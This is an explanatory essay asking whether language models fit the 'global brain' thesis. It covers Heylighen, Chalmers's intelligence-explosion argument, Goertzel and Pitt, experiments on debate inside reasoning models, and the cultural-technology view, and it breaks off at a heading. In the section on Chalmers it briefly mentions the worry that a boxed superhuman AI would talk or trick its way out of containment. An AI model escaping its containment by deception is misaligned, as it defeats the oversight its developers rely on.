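# Language Models as Distilled Human Knowledge, and the Global Brain Thesis

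## The global brain idea and how language models learn

The global brain is the network of people, computers and communication links, viewed as a single distributed intelligence. Versions of the idea predate the Second World War. Its best-known form dates from the 1990s, when researchers around Francis Heylighen in Brussels began to treat the young World Wide Web as something that could learn and perhaps think. Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. In his group's account, intelligence above the human level would come from the whole network, including the people in it.

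Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a hard case for this idea. Developers train them to predict text, and usually train them further to answer questions, reason and act. The text comes from millions of people, most of whom never knew they were contributing. But the finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy and run elsewhere, even if the people whose writing went into it are offline or dead. It can therefore be seen either as humanity's collective knowledge at work or as a machine that no longer needs the people it learned from.

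### From the world brain to the learning web

The comparison between a society and a body is ancient, and in the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer built a sociology on it. He did not extend the comparison to a brain, observing that consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal, whereas every member of a society has some. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces how later writers added the brain. An early one was Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of what is now called information science. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a passage on a screen from an armchair.

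Similarly, the novelist H. G. Wells argued in *World Brain* (1938) that the world already had the knowledge to solve many of its problems but could not use it, because it was scattered among poorly coordinated institutions. He proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia, whose specialised editors would receive, sort, summarise and compare the findings of researchers everywhere, and send revised volumes to schools, libraries and newspapers. The entire record would be stored on microfilm, so that copies could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa at once, and no single war or fire could destroy them all.

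The microfilm half of Wells's scheme describes a language model's file fairly well, but the other half depends on editors who work continuously. Wells put the core of the institution in its files and its conference rooms, and a language model has only the files. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) discusses Wells alongside George Orwell, who warned a few years later what an organisation with a monopoly on truth could do. Wells had seen that danger himself, and asked heaven to save his readers from an improvised "knowledge dictatorship".

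Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, came to a similar picture from evolution. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek for mind, meaning a layer of thought around the planet, above the layer of living things. He developed the concept alongside Édouard Le Roy and Vladimir Vernadsky, according to organism.earth. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he described this layer as having organs. Its heredity lies in schools, libraries, law and language, which hand on what genes cannot. Its brain is the mass of thinking people, whom radio, television and the new electronic computers were joining into a "Brain of brains". He noted that the comparison is imperfect, since every unit of the collective brain already thinks, unlike a nerve fibre. He also conceded that no separate centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared, but claimed that joined minds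 reach ideas, such as evolution or the atom, that no one person could have worked out alone.

Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, tried to give the idea a mechanism. In his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*, he described evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, in which separate systems integrate and a new level of control emerges, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled animals. He thought the integration of people into societies was another such transition, still under way.

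In 1989 Valentin Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn wrote *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, published on the Principia Cybernetica Web. It describes language as a collective model of reality, an extension common to all brains, which everyone works to improve and which preserves the experience of earlier generations. It defines knowledge as a model within a system that generates predictions the system can use to decide how to act. A program that has learned to predict human language seems to have absorbed much of the collective model and to meet half of the definition of knowledge, since it generates predictions. Early chatbots did not use their predictions to make decisions, but programs that now act on their own may do so.

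The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who used it in a 1982 book. In *The Global Brain and the Evolution of the WWW*, Russell describes humanity as a collective learning system whose shared knowledge far exceeds any individual's experience, though any individual can in principle reach it. He also thought that evolution tends to jump to a new level of organisation when a system reaches about ten billion units, and that the human population was heading towards that number. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) applied this argument to the Internet. Heylighen was not persuaded. The usual estimate for the human brain had risen to 100 billion neurons, ten times Russell's figure, and even a match would not explain how or why a new level would emerge.

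Heylighen wanted a global brain that could be built. He joined Turchin and Joslyn's project in 1990, founded the Global Brain Group with the mathematician Ben Goertzel in 1996, and became director of the new Global Brain Institute in 2012, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), Heylighen and Bollen proposed a web that would learn from its readers the way they thought brains learn, by strengthening the connections that get used. Each time someone follows a link, it gains strength, and neglected links weaken. If a reader goes from page A to page B to page C, the system tries new links from A to C and from B back to A, and displays only those that get enough use. Heylighen and Bollen tested this on a small scale with a web of words that started with random links, and readers' choices alone organized it into a network of related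 meanings.

They proposed answering questions by letting activation spread through such a network. Their example is an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. Even if no page discusses dogs, licking and mirrors together, "dog" connects to "animal", "mirror" to "glass" and "licking" to "touching", so activation from all three may converge on a page about animals that like to touch glass. The pair thought it safe to assume that virtually all human knowledge would be on the web within the following years, so software of this kind could find nearly any answer that existed somewhere. The system would still depend on people, because every link's strength comes from their choices and changes with them.

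Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* contrasts global brain research with artificial intelligence. AI researchers wanted to build an independently intelligent system, whereas global brain researchers wanted to amplify the intelligence people already have, individually and collectively. AI had stalled on knowledge acquisition, the work of getting what people know into a machine. Global brain researchers thought a network could skip this work because the knowledge was already in documents and people's heads. Language-model developers later got around the same bottleneck by using only the documents.

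Wikipedia is Heylighen's favourite example of collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems better than its members could alone, and it makes people's contribution to the global brain easy to see. No single editor could write it, and nobody assigns the work. One person leaves an article half-finished, a second sees the gap and fills it, and a third corrects the second. People who may never have met can therefore coordinate their work through the page itself. By 2010 the English edition had more than three million articles.

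Suppose someone downloads the whole encyclopedia and reads it offline. The copy contains everything the group had written up to that day, and any error in it stays there permanently.

Heylighen pointed out that individuals rarely merge into a larger whole in evolution, because free riders profit from the others' efforts, and he concluded that humanity does not yet count as a single organism. He argued that free riding is less of a problem on the web, because knowledge does not diminish when people share it, and contributors get reputation, feedback and improvements in return. Those incentives work only as long as other people look at the contributions.

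### How developers make a language model

Developers first collect text, such as web pages, books, articles, and computer code. They filter out some of the junk and duplicates, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict this very large body of text. The model is a network of calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the text runs "the first person to walk on the moon was Neil" and the next token is "Armstrong". If the model gave "Armstrong" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69. At one in a hundred it is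 about 4.6, and at complete certainty it is zero. The software works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Early on, the model lowers the penalty by learning spelling and grammar. Further gains have to come from learning facts, styles and patterns of argument, which also help predict what a person wrote next.

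The moon example is Russell's. In *An Intelligent Global Brain*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he said that the program trawls its data for the most likely continuation. He was right that the model looks for likely continuations, but it doesn't search its training data for them, because it no longer has that data once training ends. What it learned from thousands of sentences about Armstrong is spread across its weights, mixed in with everything else, and it computes its answer from those numbers. This is also one reason models make things up. Schneider suggests that these fabricated answers, called hallucinations, may be part of the nature of such systems, because they extrapolate from patterns.

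The result of training is stored in the weights, which make up the model file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and is far smaller than the text it was trained on. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and others keep them on their own servers. The weights normally stay fixed until the developers train the model again. Heylighen and Bollen's 1996 web and a language model both store the behaviour of many people as strengths of connections, but the web's connections run between documents that people can still open and edit.

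A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on written examples of good answers. They pay people to compare answers, then adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. They also give it tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass certain tests, and reward success. Learning from ratings and learning from checked tasks are both reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitation.

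How far a model depends on people varies with the training method. Ratings bring living people back into the process, along with their weaknesses. Schneider, for example, points out that models tend to flatter users' existing beliefs because users prefer answers that agree with them. A task that a computer can check needs no person during training, though somebody had to devise the task or the program that generates it.

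People often call all of this distillation, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. Loosely, it means condensing human knowledge into a model, as when someone describes a chatbot as the internet in distilled form. In the technical sense, it means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a second, usually smaller model to give the same answers. The second model's knowledge still comes from people, but indirectly, and it inherits whatever the first model got wrong or made up. When someone says that a company distilled a rival's model, they mean this technical procedure.

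Models now also work as agents, using software that carries out their commands to search the web, open a file, run a program or send a message. The result comes back to the model as text, the model chooses the next step, and the cycle can go on for hours without a person stepping in. This sharpens the puzzle, because an agent can do far more on its own than a chatbot that only replies, yet much of what it does is consult pages, databases and tools that other people keep up to date.

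### Three views and five questions

There are three views of what such models show. In the network view, they confirm the global brain idea that intelligence belongs to the whole network of people and machines, as Heylighen argued again in 2012, and a model is one more part of that network. In Schneider's recent version, people who both feed AI systems and take direction from them have already become working parts of one or more global brains, or will within several years. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues set out the cultural-technology view in *Science* in 2025. They compare models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what other people have learned and have no mind of their own. The standalone view is that a machine can absorb humanity's knowledge and then no longer need people.

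All three camps can agree on how the training works. They part over five questions.

1. How much of what people know does a model hold? The standalone view needs the answer to be most of what matters, including things that people do well and have never written down.
2. Can a model go beyond what people have written? If a model is a kind of library, one would expect new combinations of old material and little more.
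3. Does a trained model still need people, to check its work, tell it what has changed and keep its surroundings running?
4. What happens to shared human knowledge when people put their questions to models instead of to each other? Someone who thinks that intelligence lives in the network has most reason to worry here, since the model may be drawing on a community that its own use is thinning out.
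5. Does learning from humanity make a model safer? It may have picked up human values along with human knowledge, and it has certainly read a great deal about how people lie, cheat and seize power.

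## The global brain view that intelligence belongs to the network

Heylighen made his main case against the standalone machine in a 2012 paper, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. The paper replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who two years earlier had restated an old argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine as intelligent as they are, and then a slightly better one. According to the argument, the better machine can use its greater intelligence to design one that is better still, and so on, until a machine is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

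Chalmers also asked how to keep such a machine safe. One of his suggestions was to build it inside a simulated world, sealed off from ours, and study it there first. People who discuss this plan mostly worry that the machine would talk or trick its way out, but Heylighen argued that a mind that grew up sealed in like that would have no way of becoming superhuman, and so would never be clever enough to be a danger. His title refers to a thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it signals from a computer, so that it believes it is living an ordinary life.

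### The argument of 2012

Chalmers's argument treats intelligence as something inside a system, so that one can imagine it increasing while everything outside stays the same. Heylighen instead drew on research on embodied and embedded cognition, which studies thinking as something a body does in its surroundings. On this view, intelligence is constant adjustment to the world. A creature acts, senses what the action changed, corrects itself and acts again, which it can do only while it is in contact with its surroundings. A person carrying a full cup of coffee across a room watches the surface and keeps adjusting the tilt, rather than calculating beforehand how the coffee will move. Abstract thinking can work the same way, but more slowly. An engineer's sense of what a bridge will bear comes from many bridges, including some that collapsed.

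This account of intelligence explains why AI had stalled on the knowledge bottleneck. In the 1980s, programmers tried to copy experts by interviewing them and writing down their rules, but the lists never ended, and the experts could not put much of what they knew into words. Heylighen thought the problem was more than practical. If people build up knowledge through years of acting and being corrected, no designer can put it into a machine all at once. A machine cut off from the world can't get the knowledge by reasoning either, because logic alone doesn't show which of many possible worlds is the real one.

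Watson was an awkward case for Heylighen's argument in 2012. The IBM program had beaten two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, and it knew a great deal despite having no body and no internet connection during the match. Heylighen remarked that its knowledge came from millions of people typing text. IBM had got round the bottleneck by using work those people had already done, and they had adjusted to the world in the course of their own lives. The same reply can be made about language models.

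Heylighen then turned to the explosion itself, in which each machine applies the same step, "design something better", to the result of the last one. But repeating an operation on its own results often makes them converge on a fixed value. His example is the square root. Starting from 256, the successive roots are 16, 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. Repeated square roots of any positive number, whether a million or 0.001, approach 1, which is called a fixed point because the operation leaves it unchanged. In the same way, Heylighen argued, a closed system that kept redesigning itself would run through the improvements it could find with what it already knew, and then stop.

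The mathematics is right, but it shows only that self-improvement need not explode. Repeated doubling, for example, has no ceiling. The outcome depends on how much each round adds compared with the round before. If the first round adds 10 units and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total gain never passes 20. If each round adds a tenth more than the last, the total grows past any limit. The square root example doesn't show which of these a self-improving AI would resemble. Heylighen needs a further premise, that improvement requires new information from outside. That is plausible in medicine or politics, where nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a treatment or a law will work. It is much less plausible in chess, where a program can improve by playing itself millions of times, given only the rules.

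Self-improvement could also level off well above the best human scientists. The fixed-point argument would then hold, but there would still be a superhuman machine of the kind Chalmers describes.

Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from the network of people and computers because it has more bandwidth, the amount of information that can flow between a system and its surroundings in a given time. One machine has only the sensors and tools its builders give it, while the network has billions of people observing and handling different parts of the world at once, along with their instruments and records. The network also gains from progress in AI, because people in it can use better programs as tools, so an isolated machine would have to catch up with a network that was also improving.

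Heylighen also considered how a superhuman machine might come to care about people. Chalmers had discussed both building values in from the start and letting a machine develop them, but Heylighen doubted that either would work. He argued that people work out their values through countless dealings with the world and each other, and weigh them differently from one situation to the next, so a programmer could not copy them out as a list. Values that a machine developed in isolation would suit that isolation rather than life among people.

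### Four claims

The paper contains four claims that evidence could count against.

1. A closed system will not become superhuman. "Closed" means without rich, two-way contact with the outside world.
2. The gap between one AI and the networked collective will not shrink.
3. Self-improvement without contact with the world levels off.
4. Values cannot simply be written into a machine or grow inside it.

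On one reading, nothing could refute the second claim. If the network includes every AI that people use, it can do whatever its best AI can do, so no AI can ever overtake it, even if the people in it have nothing left to contribute. The claim is more useful if it means that an AI working with people gets better results than the same AI working alone. If that stops being true across most important kinds of work, the network is ahead only because it is defined to include the AI.

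The first and third claims are easier to test than they were in 2012. AI systems have recently produced major results in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without observing the world. AI systems also now do part of the research that goes into their successors, so researchers can start to measure whether the gains shrink from one round to the next. The fourth claim assumes that a designer must either write values into a system or let them grow in isolation. Pretraining on the human record does neither, because a model absorbs traces of what billions of people praised and condemned without anyone listing them.

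### Why language models are only a partial test

Language models do not refute Heylighen by containing so much knowledge without having bodies, because they are not brains in a vat. Their developers trained them on the human record, which people produced through an enormous amount of contact with the world, and post-training adds the judgements of living people. Hundreds of millions of people use the finished models, and many models can search the web. Heylighen can therefore say of each of their successes what he said of Watson.

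He could say this of almost anything, though, which weakens the reply. If any system that ever learned from people counts as part of the network, a standalone superhuman AI is impossible by definition, and we can't infer from the claim what machines will be able to do. Someone who studied at a university and then wrote books in a remote cabin also learned from the network, but we would not say that the university wrote them. The standalone view depends on whether a model can continue to improve after its contact with the network ends.

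With language models, contact with the world can also be separated from contact with people, a distinction the 2012 argument does not make. The case against the vat is that intelligence needs a world to correct it, but the case for the global brain needs that correction to come through people. A program that runs its own code and reads the error message is in contact with something outside itself, as is a robot that mixes a compound in a chemistry laboratory and measures the result. Neither is closed in Heylighen's sense, and neither needs a person at each step. One can therefore accept everything he wrote about constant adjustment and still expect a machine to adjust without us.

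Pretraining worked because the record of human writing already existed, and nobody has built a comparable general-purpose system without it. This also weakens the standalone view. It supports Heylighen's account of where knowledge comes from more strongly than his claim that knowledge has to stay in the network.

### Goertzel and Pitt's dissent

Ben Goertzel, who had founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, also took the idea seriously but expected a different outcome. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) lists ways to improve the odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would treat humanity well, though Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone could guarantee this. The fifth is to link AGI tightly with the global brain.

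In practice, they thought an AGI should be able to search the web and consult specialist databases, such as maps. It could also play characters in online games and virtual worlds, where it would learn language and manners from a wide range of people at once. Its developers could judge its behaviour partly by how other players responded, such as how often they chose to deal with it again. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to use systems like Wikipedia and social media to collect an explicit consensus on human values, which would feed into the AGI's highest goals. As a small precedent, they cited the New Zealand police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki.

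They saw problems with this source because people online tend to find others who already agree with them, and short posts reward quick reactions. So they recommended long, moderated exchanges between people who disagree deeply, modelled on a method used in South Africa as apartheid was ending, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. The aim was to blend the opposing views so that each side could recognise the core of its own, which is more demanding than averaging them.

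Goertzel and Pitt are close to Heylighen's fourth claim because they expect values to come from people interacting with one another and with the machine. Unlike him, they think those values could then serve as an AGI's goals.

Goertzel and Pitt advised designers to minimise how far a system rewrites itself in isolation, and to give it a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AI systems while it does so. Heylighen could have endorsed this advice for almost the opposite reason, since he expected an isolated machine to stall, whereas they feared that its self-improvement might get out of control. They called the extreme versions of this speculative and noted that unknown bottlenecks might get in the way, but they thought the risk worth planning for. Contact with people would probably slow the process down, which they accepted in order to keep it on course.

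Goertzel and Pitt explicitly disagreed with Heylighen. They expected self-improving AGI, unless somebody restricted it, to become vastly more intelligent than any system in which people are a significant part. Like Heylighen, they argued from bandwidth, but they reached the opposite conclusion. The internet lets a person look up nearly any fact, but understanding a fact means connecting it with everything else one knows, which happens only at the speed of neurons. To pass anything on, a person then has to use a keyboard, a mouse or conversation, all of which are narrow channels compared with the brain. Heylighen sees people as the network's sensors and hands, which no machine can match, while Goertzel and Pitt see them as its slow connections too.

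I think both descriptions are accurate, for different kinds of work.

A nurse at a bedside notices things that no database contains, and the network can't answer questions that depend on them without her, even if she types slowly. Her observations don't help with a long algebraic proof, so consulting her only adds delay. In 2012, people could only guess how the balance between human and machine contributions would shift as machines acquired senses and tools of their own.

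### The network view in 2026

Heylighen still defends the network view, now in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, as well as in journals. Two of the newsletter's posts from March 2026 are about language models. The subtitle of "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" links the point to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future. The other post is about whether chatbots can suffer, and its subtitle refers to their lack of goal-directedness. A third post that month describes people's role in the age of AI as growing information instead of consuming it. The podcast episode *Why AI Optimism and Our Values Can Synergize* presents him as an optimist about AI and quotes his view that integrating everyone on Earth through a computer network will produce a thinking system with abilities nobody can yet predict.

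Heylighen explains more clearly how the integration is supposed to work in a later post, *Collective Thinking*. He starts from the writer James Surowiecki's four conditions for a group to do better than its members: they have different perspectives, they can work in parallel, they don't simply copy each other, and something combines their contributions. Ordinary meetings fail to meet most of these conditions, since one person speaks at a time and an early remark can steer everything that follows. Heylighen prefers stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Termites, for example, are more likely to drop mud where there is some already, and eventually this produces a nest that no termite designed. Wikipedia editors do something similar when they respond to the state of a page.

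Heylighen's research centre in Brussels and a partner organisation had about thirty people edit one online document at the same time, anonymously and without a leader, to see whether this kind of collaboration works at speed. One session started from a blank page and produced a story called *The Museum of Unfinished*. Another produced a discussion paper on stigmergy. The story was harder because its parts depended on each other, while the paper split into sections that people chose for themselves. Heylighen reports repetition and contradictions in the drafts, and has left copies open for slower editing. The experiment did not compare the group with thirty people writing separately, or with one good writer given an hour, so it shows that such a group can produce something coherent but not that it thinks better than its members. Heylighen ends by asking whether people can collaborate with AI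 systems in the same kind of shared space.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a bolder case, built around AI, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that the idea of a single godlike machine of the Chalmers type is almost certainly mistaken. The essay appeared in *Science*, as did the 2025 article, co-written by Evans, that compares models with libraries and print. In their historical account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than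 he was.

In this view, language models are the next step, "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". Evans and colleagues infer that the way to stronger AI is to build richer societies of people and machines. They call teams of people and AI agents "centaurs", and describe agents that copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and merge the results. They would also shift much of the responsibility for keeping AI safe from individual models to institutions. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, with some systems auditing others.

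Schneider, who also expects people and AI systems to form global brains, is more worried about what such networks might come to want.

The historical argument has a weak point, which is that every earlier step linked separate brains that could not share their contents directly. Language and institutions may have mattered so much because they got around that limit. Copies of one model start with identical weights and can pass each other complete records of what they have done. They may still gain from dividing up work, but we can't infer how much from the history of primates and scribes.

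The essay also changes who is in the network. Heylighen's definition is about integrating all the individuals on the planet. Evans and colleagues picture eight billion people among hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, and they say that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will not be biological. They keep people involved for a political reason, arguing that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good reason to want people there, but it doesn't show that the society of agents would stop working without them. If the agents could run without live contact with people, they would form a standalone system, however many of them there were.

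### Debate inside a single model

The strongest experimental support that Evans and colleagues cite comes from inside individual models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary assistants, including close relatives of both. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. Another model then counted signs of conversation in the working.

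The reasoning models' working looked much more like an argument between people. At similar lengths, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 34 percentage points more likely than the related model's to contain a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoints. In a reasoning model's working on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The ordinary assistant worked through the same problem in a single voice, never corrected itself and got it wrong.

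The judging model was fairly good at telling real speakers apart. Given transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it assigned the words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But those transcripts did have several speakers. People working alone also mutter "wait, that's wrong", so a judge told to look for voices in a model's reasoning may split one reasoner changing its mind into several speakers.

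Kim and colleagues therefore tried to change the amount of conversation directly. They used a smaller model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and a tool that breaks its internal activity down into 32,768 recurring patterns. One pattern is active on words such as "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise in conversation. They tested the model on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they amplified the pattern and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

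This shows that the pattern affects the result, though it is less clear that conversation is the cause. Amplifying a random conversational pattern beat amplifying a random non-conversational one by only about four percentage points, so most of the gain is specific to surprise. The amplified model also checked its results nearly six more times per problem, so "Oh!" may simply be a good cue for looking again. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for only part of the gain, but the rest could come from any unmeasured effect of the pattern.

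Their training experiments are more persuasive. They took a small model straight from pretraining and rewarded it for correct answers to the same sort of puzzle, with a small bonus for correct formatting and nothing for style. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's output began to include questions to itself and disagreements with itself. In a second experiment, they first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogue and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologue. Early in the reward training that followed, the dialogue group scored about 38% and the monologue group about 28%. With a different small model the gap was wider, 40% against 18%. The first kind of model eventually caught up without any such preparation, by developing a conversational style during reward training. The models were very small and the tasks simple, so the effect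 may be a different size in the systems people use now.

Evans and colleagues call the behaviour emergent, since nobody trained the models to hold debates. The reward stage did not train for debate, but pretraining had already shown the models a huge amount of human text, much of which consists of people asking, objecting and correcting one another. Reinforcement learning may have favoured this existing habit because it helped. This would be an example of the human record carrying not only facts but also ways of arguing, which a model can use when nobody else is present.

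It is unclear whether this supports the network view or shows that a single model can contain the network. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. They add that the difference may not be sharp, since thinkers such as George Herbert Mead held that human thought is an internalised conversation. Heylighen, too, writes that the brain has no single controller, and he borrows Marvin Minsky's phrase "society of mind" for the way its parts cooperate. But if one brain can contain a society, so can one model, and the social nature of intelligence is no longer an argument against the standalone machine. The global brain view was distinctive in claiming that the members had to be separate and that most of them had to be people.

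Voices in a single chain of reasoning do not fully meet Surowiecki's conditions. They speak one at a time, and each is shaped by everything said before it. By Heylighen's standards that is a meeting, the format he trusts least. The voices also share one set of weights, so a sceptic and an enthusiast will both rely on a false claim the model has learned.

Averaging many people's estimates reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose 25 people estimate a quantity and each is typically off by 10. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 2, because the errors largely cancel. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the average is typically off by about 7, and adding more people with the same correlation barely lowers that. In general, the squared error of the average is the squared individual error multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n, where n is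 the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors.

Running several copies of a model does not automatically solve this. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a thesis on debate between models, lists different starting views as one requirement for collective reasoning, but notes that in most studies researchers use large, similar models and encourage them to cooperate. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites related work in which populations of models developed shared biases of their own, and in which dense communication was associated with settling too early on one scientific idea. Human groups do this too, and Heylighen calls it collective stupidity.

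Debate does more than average opinions, however. A second voice can notice that 30 minus 25 is not 6 without any information the first one lacked. On problems like the number puzzles, where everything needed is on the page and anyone can check the answer, a model arguing with itself can gain much of what a group would have offered. But if the question is whether a new drug is harming patients in a particular hospital, a pharmacist who works there can add information that five voices with the same training can't give each other.

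## The view that language models are cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare a language model with a printing press or a market, through which some people make use of what others have learned. On their account, debating a model's intelligence is the same mistake as debating a library's. Like the network view, theirs traces a model's abilities back to a great many people, but the network view treats the model as a participant in collective thinking, or as several participants arguing inside one machine.

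The four authors are Henry Farrell, a political scientist; Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn; Cosma Shalizi, a statistician; and James Evans, the sociologist who later co-wrote the essay on societies of AI agents. Eighteenth-century advances in print played a part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and they think this comparison should lead people to expect larger effects from language models.

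### Libraries, print and card catalogues

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) notes that people pass on every technology, but a cultural technology changes how they pass things on. Writing lets people learn from the dead, print gives thousands of people the same text at once, and a catalogue helps a reader find one book among a million. In each case, somebody put what they had learned into a lasting form, and somebody else learned from it.

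A library gives the reader a passage that somebody wrote, whereas a language model composes a new one. Shalizi explains the difference statistically. Few prompts exactly match anything in the training text, so the model has to treat similar-looking passages as interchangeable to predict what comes next. This lets it give sensible answers to new questions, but it can also make the model ignore a distinction that rarely mattered in its training text and matters a great deal to the person asking. Shalizi considers this a new way of retrieving information, and he compares worrying that it will turn into an uncontrollable intelligence to having nightmares about a library card catalogue.

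The idea behind this view comes from the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence from intellect in 1959. Intelligence belongs to a living person and dies with them, while intellect is what intelligent people have left behind for everyone to use. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took several acts of intelligence to invent, but which millions of people who could never have invented it now use. Intellect can make up for a lack of intelligence, but if intellect were destroyed, only intelligent people could rebuild it.

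Much of this shared stock consists of formulas. Scientific papers in one field nearly all follow the same plan, so readers know where to look for the chemicals used. Apprentices learn such forms by reading many examples and trying their own, often without being able to state the rules. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all of these forms. In the March 2026 talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) described generative AI as mechanised tradition, and added that human culture is also fairly formulaic and that this is fine.

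### How a price summarises a market

Farrell and colleagues also compare language models to social technologies. Unlike libraries, these help strangers act together, by condensing what many people know and want. The main examples are markets, bureaucracies and elections, and the clearest case is prices, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described them.

Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a flood closes a large mine, and the price of tin rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A food company that has never heard of the mine notices the price and moves some of its products into glass jars. A scrap dealer starts collecting old solder. Both respond sensibly to the flood without knowing that it happened, because they can tell from the price that tin is now scarcer, which is all they need to know.

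The price leaves out nearly everything else. If a new factory had started buying tin, the price might have risen by the same $6, and nobody could tell from the number alone which event had caused it. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning that they are incomplete and selective and that nobody can recover the original from them. A coarse-graining is a summary that drops detail so that someone can use it. Prices, gross domestic product and election results are all examples. Macaques rely on one too, as Farrell and Shalizi note in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The monkeys signal submission to each other, and the pattern of signals gives the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight.

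A language model condenses an enormous body of text, keeping broad patterns and losing detail. Unlike a catalogue, it can also rewrite text, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose or a legal contract into plain English. Farrell and colleagues think it may do for written culture what large markets do for the economy.

The comparison with prices is weaker because models are slower to change. A price changes whenever people trade, and traders who misjudge tin lose money, so they have a reason to correct mistakes quickly. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that developers update the largest models only at long intervals, and people who post falsehoods online usually lose nothing when a model learns them. In this respect a model is more like a census, which officials compile at great expense and then use for years while the population changes.

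### Blind spots and power

Farrell and Shalizi want to know two things about any coarse-graining: what it leaves out, and who gains from the omission.

Developers train a model to predict well on average, which can come at the expense of unusual cases. Suppose that 99% of the training text deals with common situations and 1% with rare ones. A small change to the weights lowers the average penalty for wrong predictions by 0.01 on the common text and raises it by 0.9 on the rare text. The overall penalty falls by 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.9, which is 0.0009, so the training software will accept the change. Yet on the rare text the model now typically gives the right word less than half the probability it gave before. Its output may also give no sign that it is unreliable in those cases.

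Larger models can learn more of the rare cases, which eases the trade-off. Developers can also add rare examples, but only for cases they have thought of. Farrell and Shalizi expect the weakness to persist for small groups of people and for anything new.

Their example of who gains, taken from the historian William Cronon, is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants set up a few broad grades so that buyers could order a quantity of grain without inspecting it. Suppose any load scoring at least 60 earned the top grade. The owner of a grain elevator, where farmers sold their harvest, could mix equal amounts of grain scoring 70 and 50 and sell it all as top grade, having paid the lower price for half of it. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, since the rules looked technical and neutral.

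A coarse-graining can also mislead the people in charge of it. Before 2008, central bankers followed a few key variables, which looked stable, and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

### The applicant and the letter writers

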